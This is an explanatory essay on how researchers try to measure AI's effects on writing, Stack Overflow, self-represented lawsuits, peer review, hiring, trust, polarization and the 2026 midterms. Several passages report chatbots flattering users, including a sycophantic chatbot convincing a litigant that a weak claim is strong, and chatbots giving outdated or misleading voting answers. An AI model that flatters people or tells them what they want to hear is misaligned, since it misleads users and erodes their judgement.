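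In biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues searched for a list of words that had become common by 2024 and still found more of them at the end of 2025. Papers take months to appear, and many authors use other companies' models, so the list may not be outdated yet. Some authors may also have started using the words in their own writing. Researchers can update the list, but as more text becomes AI-assisted, it gets harder to tell how people would write without AI.

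Early ChatGPT was also unusually easy to study because most chatbot users used it for about 18 months, and it had very distinctive habits. When several models use "crucial" unusually often, a rise in the word is evidence of AI but not of any particular model.

### Similar words and similar opinions

Word counts can also show whether people's writing is becoming more alike. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers contained far fewer marker words than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 the words were almost equally common in both groups. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader concern about language becoming less varied.

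Liang and colleagues measured how similar each computer science abstract was to the one most like it, then split the abstracts into a more similar half and a less similar half. By September 2024, AI had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the more similar half and 18.7% in the other. AI may make abstracts more alike, or researchers in crowded fields, whose papers are similar anyway, may use AI to publish faster. A comparison with papers from 2022 gives some support to the first explanation. Papers from 2023 with high and low AI use were about equally similar to the 2022 papers, but those with high use were more similar to other 2023 papers.

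Similarly worded abstracts can still report different ideas. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that dependence on language models could make reasoning more uniform as well as language, but their data can't show whether this has happened. An author may use a chatbot only to polish the English, or may take the whole argument from one and reword it so that word counts wouldn't detect the chatbot's influence.

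The same problem is worse for trust and polarization. Someone who has lost confidence in the courts because of a chatbot gives a pollster the same answer as someone who read about a corrupt judge. A chatbot's influence would be easiest to detect if it spread a distinctive claim. If several models produced the same false statistic about a tax, researchers could count how often it appeared in speeches and letters to newspapers, as they do with "delve". A chatbot that merely agrees with its users leaves no such trace, because the arguments it gives them are mostly ones that people on their side were already making.

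## What institutions' own records show

Courts, scientific journals and public forums keep records detailed enough for researchers to count every case instead of surveying a sample, and the records start long before ChatGPT. Marker words show that people now send institutions a lot of AI-assisted writing, and researchers can use these records to help find out what happens when institutions receive it.

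Institutions' records are better evidence of how much work they do than of how well they do it. A journal's records show which papers its editors accepted, but not which ones they should have accepted. If the editors' judgement got worse, the records might look the same. Researchers have detected large changes in the number and style of the texts that institutions receive, but the claim that institutions now work worse is mostly an inference.

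### Questions on Stack Overflow

Since 2008, programmers have asked questions on Stack Overflow, where volunteers answer them in public. ChatGPT let them get answers in private. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was worse at answering. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other forums. An early version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated the fall in weekly posts at 16%.

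Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions since November 2022. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives a total of 108,563 for that month and 25,566 for December 2024. Techzine reports 3,862 for December 2025, and PPC Land reports 1,442 for July 2026 (*Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*).

The comparison with other forums covers only the first six months, and Stack Overflow had other problems. Stack Overflow's decline began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. Many users blame hostile moderators. The company laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, and in 2024 users protested about how a partnership with OpenAI would use their data. The layoffs and protests came too late to explain the 25% fall, but they may have contributed to the later collapse.

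A smaller site shows that a decline after ChatGPT's release may have another cause. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But cryptocurrencies slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump, between 2018 and 2020, had cut the number of questions by 64%.

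The kinds of question that disappeared from Stack Overflow suggest that AI was a major cause of the decline. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its launch, while advanced ones grew from 15% to 53.8%. Across 30 programming languages, the changes were largest in those with the most existing questions on the site, which chatbots could have learned from. Hostile moderators may also drive beginners away, but that began years before ChatGPT, and Han and colleagues found no similar shift in the mix of topics in an earlier period, from 2019 to 2022.

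Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. This is true of the shares of basic and advanced questions, but the total collapsed, so advanced questions became much rarer too. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,100 in December 2025, a fall of 87%. Basic questions fell by more than 99%.

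Other forums have held up much better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared a control group of Reddit communities with communities whose questions a chatbot can answer, and its confidence interval excludes a decline of more than 3.4%. Perhaps people go to Reddit partly for company. Or perhaps Stack Overflow had become so unpleasant that its users left as soon as they had somewhere else to go. In that case, AI and moderation caused its decline together, and we can't sensibly divide the decline between them.

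It is harder to say what the public has lost. The site's archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still there, and question counts don't measure how many people read it. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot is no worse off. In the first version of their paper, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry about the future, because people and AI models can't learn from answers that nobody posts. Counting questions can't show how much this matters.

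### Lawsuits without lawyers

More people are representing themselves in American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone represented themselves stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2023, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so many of the new cases probably come from people who would otherwise not have gone to court.

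Because no group of plaintiffs lacked access to chatbots, the closest substitute for a comparison group is other types of case. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in fields such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, but barely changed in patents and product liability, where a case usually needs expertise long after the complaint. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in local rules is an unlikely explanation.

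Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample overrepresents lawyers' complaints, so the share of self-represented people's complaints that AI wrote could well be higher than 18%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that economic hardship could explain the surge, because household debt rose and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and Shah and Levy found that almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, whose self-represented cases nearly doubled. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Data on fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford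 to file, also weaken the hardship explanation. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million federal cases, found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's launch.

Georgetown Law's other explanation is stronger. In 2025 the federal government stopped pursuing many consumer and civil rights cases, which may have left people to sue for themselves. That could account for part of the rise in 2025, but not for the three points the share had already gained in 2024. Georgetown Law also questions the detector. The benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal text, but their own data provide a test for false alarms, and the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the surge. It still seems the most likely main cause, though nobody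 can say how many of the cases it accounts for.

### Whether the courts work worse

If AI lets people file weak cases that they would once have dropped, judges should be dismissing a larger share of self-represented cases. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% after, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Courts also finished these cases as quickly as they had before the pandemic.

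The courts' workload has clearly grown, however. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and so on) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The number of cases also rose, so the total per court was up 158%. The courts' records don't show worse or slower results, but they might look the same if judges were keeping up by giving each case less thought.

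Cohen-Sasson's results seem less reassuring. He scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on marker words, variety of vocabulary and evenness of sentence length, and flagged the highest-scoring ones as likely AI-assisted. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.40 for the rest. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others.

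Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons. Chatbots may add citations without strengthening the facts that a judge looks for, or make filing so easy that people bring weaker cases. A sycophantic chatbot may also convince someone that their weak claim is strong. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The comparison includes only cases that had already ended, and the share of complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged rose throughout the period, so the flagged ones are more recent on average. Suppose judges dismiss half of all complaints after six months and the other half settle after eighteen. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases among complaints filed two years ago, but all of the finished cases among complaints filed one year ago. Flagged complaints would therefore have a higher dismissal rate even if judges treated both kinds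 identically. Cohen-Sasson warns that pending cases could distort his results, and comparing complaints filed in the same quarter would remove most of this problem.

Even taken at face value, the gap would barely change the courts' overall dismissal rate. After subtracting the share that the method would have flagged before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson attributes about 14% of these complaints to AI. If the dismissal rate is 7.5 points higher in those complaints, the overall rate rises by about one point.

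Wins are even less informative because they are rare. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Cohen-Sasson had only 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment for comparing win rates, and plaintiffs won three of them.

### Scientific papers

Scientists who use AI appear to write many more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They treated an author as having adopted AI from the first abstract that their detection method flagged, then compared the change in that author's monthly output with the change for similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics,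 mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

A growing field could produce the same pattern, since AI researchers are likely to use chatbots and their field is expanding quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore excluded the core AI fields. A harder problem is that adopters are identified from the papers they submit, so authors who submit more papers have more chances to be flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts (an invented figure), someone who wrote one paper in a year would have a 5% chance of being counted as an adopter, and someone who wrote ten would have a 40% chance. Authors would then tend to be flagged during their most productive periods, and AI would seem to have raised their output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity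 and say that their study doesn't identify causes.

They also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They based their measure of complexity on word and sentence length, and judged quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

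Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. If the science was weak, the language didn't hide it from the reviewers, who gave those papers low scores. The result is good evidence that editors can no longer treat elaborate prose as a quick sign of quality, but it doesn't show that peer review started letting bad papers through. Reviewers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked down sound papers for it. The study can't rule this out because the reviewers' judgement is its only measure of quality.

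AI-assisted peer review would make that measure less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could help by checking methods and claims, but they are unsure whether the agents would keep reviews focused on substance. If reviewers let a chatbot choose their scores, and it gave higher scores to chatbot-written prose, polished papers would score well again. A researcher who repeated the ICLR analysis might then conclude that complex writing was once again a sign of quality, even though reviewers were no longer checking the papers' quality themselves.

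### Job applications

Cover letters have lost some of their value in the same way. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and among the people they hired, a tailored proposal no longer predicted who would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own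 AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

The study is a before-and-after comparison of one website, with no control group. Fewer vacancies can't explain much, since the number of jobs in the sample fell only from about 1,440 a month to 1,380. But applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers with 63 proposals may read each one less carefully. That could explain why employers stopped paying for tailored proposals, but not why those proposals stopped predicting who would finish the job.

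Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with all the information in the proposals removed. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. If the model is right, losing this information would have these effects on its own.

In the actual data, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, and freelancers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. If employers were hiring less able people, one might expect more unfinished jobs. Chatbots may have hidden the damage to hiring by helping those people with the coding as well as the proposal, or the damage may be smaller than the model implies.

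### When good writing stops indicating good work

Elaborate prose, a tailored proposal and a well-cited complaint all used to take skill or effort, so readers could infer something about the writer from them. Economists call such a feature a *signal*. A signal works only while people whose work is poor find it harder to produce than others do, and AI makes it easy for everyone.

Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, of which 50 are sound. Without AI, 40 of the sound papers and 10 of the weak ones are well written. An editor who reads only the well-written papers reads 50, and 80% of them are sound. If AI makes 95% of both kinds well written, the editor has 95 papers to read, and only half of them are sound. The research is no worse than before, but the editor has to do far more work to find the sound papers.

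The same change misleads anyone who uses writing to track quality. In this example, the share of well-written papers rises from 50% to 95%, which looks like a huge improvement. The choice of measure can also decide whether science seems to be getting harder or easier to read. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became sharply more complex while the sentences became simpler. An index that combines word length and sentence length would miss part of both changes.

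The website also recorded who finished the job, so Galdin and Silbert could tell that proposals no longer predicted this. For a scientific paper, the equivalent is whether other researchers can build on the result, which may take years to find out. Until then, a journal that relied on good writing to select papers would have no sign that its selection had got worse.

### Where AI helps, and how institutions adapt

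AI may also make institutions better at their work. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing, which added an AI chatbot in February 2023, with people who came through Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often relative to Google users, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. This is evidence that AI search doesn't send everyone to the same famous papers. The increase in output was largest, up to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. If those figures reflect a real effect, journals may be receiving good research that once stalled because its authors struggled with English.

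Some institutions can restrict what they accept when they receive too much text. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, after AI-written stories helped push submissions to five times the usual level. Federal courts can't turn plaintiffs away in the same way, and only Congress can give them more judges. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or letting judges use AI themselves.

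Editors and employers can also judge writers by their reputation instead of their writing. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journals will do this, which would favour well-known scientists and undo some of the gains for everyone else. Reputation would also be a poor substitute on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's ratings, past jobs and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

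## Long-run trends in trust and polarization

Courts and journals keep records of what they do, but researchers have to survey the public to find out whether people trust them. Pollsters have asked some of the same questions for more than sixty years, so their surveys can show how trust and partisan hostility were changing long before chatbots, though they are much less useful for explaining why.

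### Trends that began before the internet

Most of the decline in Americans' trust in the federal government since 1958 happened before the web existed. The Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government: 1958–2025* tracks one of the longest American survey series, on how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In 1958, about three-quarters answered "just about always" or "most of the time". By the end of the 1970s, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, only about a quarter did. In September 2025, 17% did.

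Partisan hostility rose later and more steadily. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* reports that the average gap between Americans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other one rose from 27 points out of 100 in 1978 to 56 in 2020. The United States had the largest increase among the twelve rich democracies in the study, which covers four decades. The gap grew more slowly in five others, including Canada and Switzerland, and shrank in six, including Britain, Germany and Sweden.

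Trends in trust differ between institutions. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined thousands of surveys and found that between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points in the average democracy, while trust in the police rose by about thirteen.

Even a well-measured trend can mislead. If lukewarm Democrats start calling themselves independents, the remaining Democrats will be more hostile to Republicans on average, even though nobody's feelings have changed. Many surveys have also moved online, where people tend to give colder ratings than they would to an interviewer.

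### Whether the internet was to blame

Researchers have spent two decades trying to determine whether the internet and social media caused part of the rise in polarization. As with chatbots, this is hard to establish because the technology reached almost everyone within a few years.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's best-known test of whether the internet drives polarization is *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017). They combined eight measures of polarization into an index and compared age groups from the mid-1990s onwards. The index and all but one of the eight measures rose more among people over 65 than among people aged 18 to 39, even though young adults took up the internet and social media far more. If using them were the main cause of polarization, young adults should have polarized faster. A simple statistical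 model based on the differences between age groups implied that the internet explained only a small share of the growth in polarization.

The cross-country trends support the same conclusion. The internet spread through all twelve countries, but polarization fell in half of them. Something else must have mattered a great deal, though the internet could still have increased polarization in countries already prone to division, such as the United States.

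*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) examined 496 articles. In established democracies, the studies tended to associate digital media with lower political trust, more populism and more polarization. In autocracies and new democracies, they more often associated it with benefits such as greater political participation. But only a small minority of the articles used methods that can separate cause from correlation. The rest can't show, for example, whether social media polarizes people or polarized people use more social media.

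The age comparison and the review can both be right, because the age comparison assumes that the internet mainly affects the people who use it. A 75-year-old who has never been online might watch a cable host read out angry tweets every evening. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026), an essay on whether chatbots can sway voters, notes that sociologists have described this kind of indirect influence since the 1950s. In their account, "opinion leaders" follow the media and discuss what they learn with the people around them, and these conversations persuade people more than the media do. If the internet's influence spreads this way, comparing heavy users with light users will miss much of it.

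The dispute has also lasted because the best studies measure different things. In a three-month trial on individuals, removing Facebook's algorithm did not measurably change attitudes. A study that followed whole regions over a decade found that the arrival of mobile internet lowered confidence in governments. These results are compatible, but neither is enough to determine how social media affected American politics.

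### Repeating the age test for chatbots

Researchers could repeat the age comparison for chatbots, since young people have again adopted the technology first. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had ever used one, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

But a small effect would be very hard to find this way. Suppose using a chatbot changes a person's hostility by 0.02 sd. The gap in use is 43 percentage points, so the average would move by only 0.0086 sd more among the young than among the old. The sample-size rule from the section on statistical power gives about 212,000 people per group for a difference that small. Comparing changes between two surveys, each with a fresh sample, doubles this to about 424,000 people per age group in each survey. National election surveys typically interview a few thousand people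 in total.

If chatbots had moved their users by half a standard deviation, an age comparison would probably show it, unless something else was moving the two age groups apart at the same time. An effect that large from the internet would also have shown up.

### Everything else that changed after 2022

A researcher who compares 2021 with 2025 is measuring the combined effect of ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, and other major events. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and American inflation reached 9% that summer, the highest in forty years. In the two years after ChatGPT's launch, Twitter changed many of its rules under its new owner, and prosecutors charged a former president who then won re-election. The same problem affects the study of political debate on Reddit.

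Trust in American courts shows how comparing trust before and after ChatGPT's release could mislead. According to Gallup, the share of Americans with confidence in their judicial system and courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in 2024. ChatGPT was released about midway through that period. But in the same four years, the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion and Donald Trump went on trial, which are much more obvious reasons for confidence to change. If chatbots had raised or lowered confidence by one percentage point, the effect would be impossible to detect in a 24-point decline.

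Media habits also changed as chatbots spread. Pew Research Center's newsletter *What is your civic personality?* reports that 13% of Americans called social media their most important way of getting news in 2026, up from 5% in 2022. Many people blame social media for polarization. If social media and chatbots both affect it, the national trend shows only their combined effect.

### A rise in trust that nobody experienced

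Surveys that compare AI users with non-users over time can't isolate AI's effect on trust and polarization, because people choose whether to use AI, and the kind of person who chooses it changes from year to year.

In an invented country of 100 people, 50 are trusting and rate the courts at 70 out of 100, and the other 50 are distrustful and rate them at 40. Nobody changes their mind. In 2024, 20 people use chatbots, and 10 of them are trusting. By 2026, another 30 have started, and 25 of those are trusting.

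| | 2024 | 2026 | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 10 trusting, 10 distrustful: 55 | 35 trusting, 15 distrustful: 61 | +6 |
| Non-users | 40 trusting, 40 distrustful: 55 | 15 trusting, 35 distrustful: 49 | −6 |
| Everyone | 50 trusting, 50 distrustful: 55 | 50 trusting, 50 distrustful: 55 | 0 |

Trust in courts rises by six points among chatbot users and falls by six among non-users. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups would produce an estimate that chatbots raise trust by twelve points, when they have no effect. Checking earlier trends wouldn't help much, because the two groups looked identical in 2024.

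Real adoption could easily work like this. In a Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans who don't use chatbots said distrust of their accuracy was a reason, and 45% said it was a major reason. Someone who is wary of chatbots may well be wary of judges too, although the two kinds of distrust are different.

According to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), young adults use chatbots the most but are also the most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and for them personally. A poll that compares people by chatbot use without adjusting for age could therefore make it look as if using chatbots turns people against AI.

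Interviewing the same people every year would solve the problem in the table, since it would show that none of the 100 had changed. These surveys, called *panels*, are expensive, and people drop out. They also don't show which change came first unless the interviews are close together.

A change in trust can lead someone to start using AI. Suppose a man loses faith in newspapers in 2025 and starts taking his questions to a chatbot in 2026. If a panel survey interviews him only in 2024 and at the end of 2026, he will have gone from a non-user who trusts the press to a user who doesn't, and it will look as if the chatbot caused his distrust. This problem is called *reverse causation*. The historian Stephen Mihm, in a column in the Times Leader, observes that Americans who tell pollsters they don't trust the media are increasingly turning to AI for information, as one would expect if distrust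 of the media drives people to chatbots. Interviews every two or three months would at least show which change came first, but something else, such as a podcast that attacks newspapers and praises chatbots, could still have caused both.

### Too few countries

Researchers could check whether polarization grew faster in countries where more people use chatbots. Comparing countries avoids the problem that, within a country, people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. But very few countries have comparable surveys, and many surveys of partisan hostility are run only around elections. By the end of 2026, a typical country had one or two readings since ChatGPT's launch.

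In a comparison of twelve countries, like Boxell and colleagues', a correlation between AI use and the growth of polarization has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, its true value would have to be about 0.73. AI use would then account for roughly half of the variation between the countries' trends, which is a larger effect than anyone expects. Adding more years of data helps less than it seems to, because observations from successive years are correlated and events such as the 2022 energy crisis affected many European countries at once.

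Countries that adopt AI quickly also tend to be richer and better educated, so differences in wealth or education could produce even a strong correlation across twelve countries.

### Whether chatbots moderate or entrench people's views

There is little direct evidence on chatbots and polarization, so the debate relies on simulations and analogies. The most prominent example is John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), which used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) names the source as the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

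Burn-Murdoch had language models play survey respondents and discuss politics with leading chatbots. Grok moved most of these simulated users to the right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved most of them slightly to the left. On average, all the chatbots moved simulated users with extreme views towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics and could have flattered them.

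James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that a conversation between two language models is not a good guide to how a chatbot affects a person. He also describes how the analysis calculated the change in each user's opinion:

new position = 0.8 × user's old position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

If that description is right, much of the result follows from the formula itself, because any chatbot that gives all users the same answer closes a fifth of the gap between them, however partisan the answer is. Suppose 0 is the far left and 10 the far right, and the chatbot takes position 4 with everyone. A user at 0 moves to 0.8 and a user at 10 moves to 8.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. A chatbot that took position 9 with everyone would also shrink it to 8.

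The simulation can test how far each chatbot's answers change with the user. But flattery can hardly do any harm in this formula, because a user at 9 stays at 9 if the chatbot simply agrees. The formula shows polarization only when the chatbot takes a more extreme position than the user's own. It cannot represent the effects that critics of flattery worry about, which are that people will keep the same opinion but become surer of it, or come to dislike those who disagree.

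According to UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight from the British persuasion study in *Science*. Researchers told most of the chatbots in that study to persuade people, so it doesn't show that people move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says in ordinary use. Rosen-Birch's other complaint, that Burn-Murdoch's article ignored sycophancy, is unfair because the article addresses it. Trials with real people are better evidence than either side's argument. In those trials so far, ordinary chatbots have left the partisan gap unchanged or brought people's choices slightly closer together.

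Supporters of the moderating view also point to how chatbots are built and used. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) argues that developers build chatbots mainly for business customers, who need accurate answers, whereas social media rewards engagement. Mihm compares chatbots to the American television networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave a mass audience much the same news. He thinks models drift towards the middle because they produce the most likely answer, and warns that this could lead to a new kind of groupthink.

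Both arguments have gaps. A chatbot's most likely answer depends on the question and can change if the user reveals their politics. Kotran's argument applies to people who use a chatbot *instead of* scrolling a feed, but social media became more important for news between 2022 and 2026, so many people may be doing both. David Rand, a researcher on the persuasion trials, told Marketplace (*Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, 2026) that he gives his own chatbots a standing instruction not to tell him what he wants to hear, presumably because they sometimes do.

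National surveys can't show which of these views is right, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose 60% of chatbot users mostly look things up, which makes them 2 points less hostile to the other party, and 40% mostly vent to a chatbot that agrees with them, which makes them 3 points more hostile. The average change is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 3 = 0. The trend would also be flat if chatbots were moderating people while social media polarized them, or if hostility would have fallen without flattering chatbots. Burn-Murdoch and his critics could therefore each explain a flat trend.

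Measuring the spread of opinion, or comparing different kinds of users, would reveal some of this. In the example, the two groups move five points apart. Researchers could detect that gap by asking panel members how they use chatbots, as well as whether they do.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI-generated advertisements were common. No deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording of a real person) caused a scandal, though many people had expected one to. Kotran quotes a field report by Harvard's Ash Center, which as of late October had found no standout cases of deepfakes significantly misleading any group of voters.

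The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated spending on AI-generated ads at $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle and over $137 million by October 2026, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). After the election, the estimate was at least $187 million. Many ads don't disclose that they use AI, so the project relies on press coverage and trained students to identify them, as its researchers explain in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). This method will tend to miss the more convincing fakes, so the true total is almost certainly higher.

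Candidates' losses are weak evidence that AI-generated political ads didn't work, since a candidate who would have lost by three points and gained half a point from an ad still loses. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but it bases its conclusion about voters on the opinions of strategists. Because nearly all the spending was on one side, comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who didn't would mostly mean comparing Republicans with Democrats in a midterm under a Republican president, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms.

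The absence of a scandal is evidence against one kind of harm, in which a single convincing fake deceives many people. Journalists, opponents and fact-checkers all have reasons to look for such a fake, and they would probably have found it. They would not find a diffuse effect this way, because it involves no single incident to expose.

AI chatbots sometimes give wrong answers about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a non-profit group's test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of their answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that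 some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through a developer interface. The group said it had also checked the public website and found comparable results. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report another audit, in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92 to 95% of the time.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for election information, mostly to learn about candidates and issues. If a quarter of them (an invented share) asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, then about 0.12% of adults got a misleading answer, or roughly 300,000 people and about a hundred per county. Most of them would have found the right information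 in time, and the few who missed a deadline would probably have blamed themselves. Newspapers would have no story to report, and no poll could detect such a small change in turnout.

Such an effect may not matter much, since the errors don't obviously favour either party. A slant in how chatbots describe candidates would be just as hard to see and could matter more. It could also reach more people than the 8% suggests. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* cites a survey by a trade body for political consultants, in which at least 38% of voters had learned something about the election from an AI-written summary in their search results. Campaigns were already rewriting their websites to influence what chatbots would tell voters about them.

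Some political campaigns used AI in private messages to voters. The Hindustan Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company whose software holds personalised conversations with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using such texts to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Outsiders can't easily count these messages, let alone read them. A year before the vote, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that some of the most important uses might stay hidden until later, just as the Trump campaign's use of Facebook data through the firm Cambridge Analytica in 2016 became widely known only afterwards.

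Deepfakes could lower trust even without deceiving anyone. A University of California San Diego poll, cited by KPBS, found that 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. If that concern makes people doubt real videos or honest election results, AI's reputation will have lowered public trust, and inspecting election ads would not reveal this effect.

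## Tracing an effect to a particular model behaviour

Even if researchers overcame these problems and established that chatbots had made Americans two points more hostile to the other party, a developer who wanted to undo the damage wouldn't know what to change. The cause might be the model's tendency to agree with users, its refusal to discuss some subjects or the news sites it cites, and fixing one of these wouldn't fix the others.

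### One difference and several unknowns

In an invented example, a new release makes a chatbot more agreeable, less likely to refuse political questions, and more likely to cite partisan websites. Hostility among its users then rises by 2 points compared with what it would have been:

2 = effect of agreeableness + effect of refusals + effect of sources

Effects of 2, 0 and 0 fit this equation, and so do 5, −2 and −1. In the second case, a developer who reversed the whole release would also lose two changes that were reducing hostility. Later releases could provide more equations, but only if they changed the same behaviours in different proportions and each behaviour had the same effect every time. The effects also may not add up, since agreeableness might affect hostility only once the model stops refusing to talk about politics.

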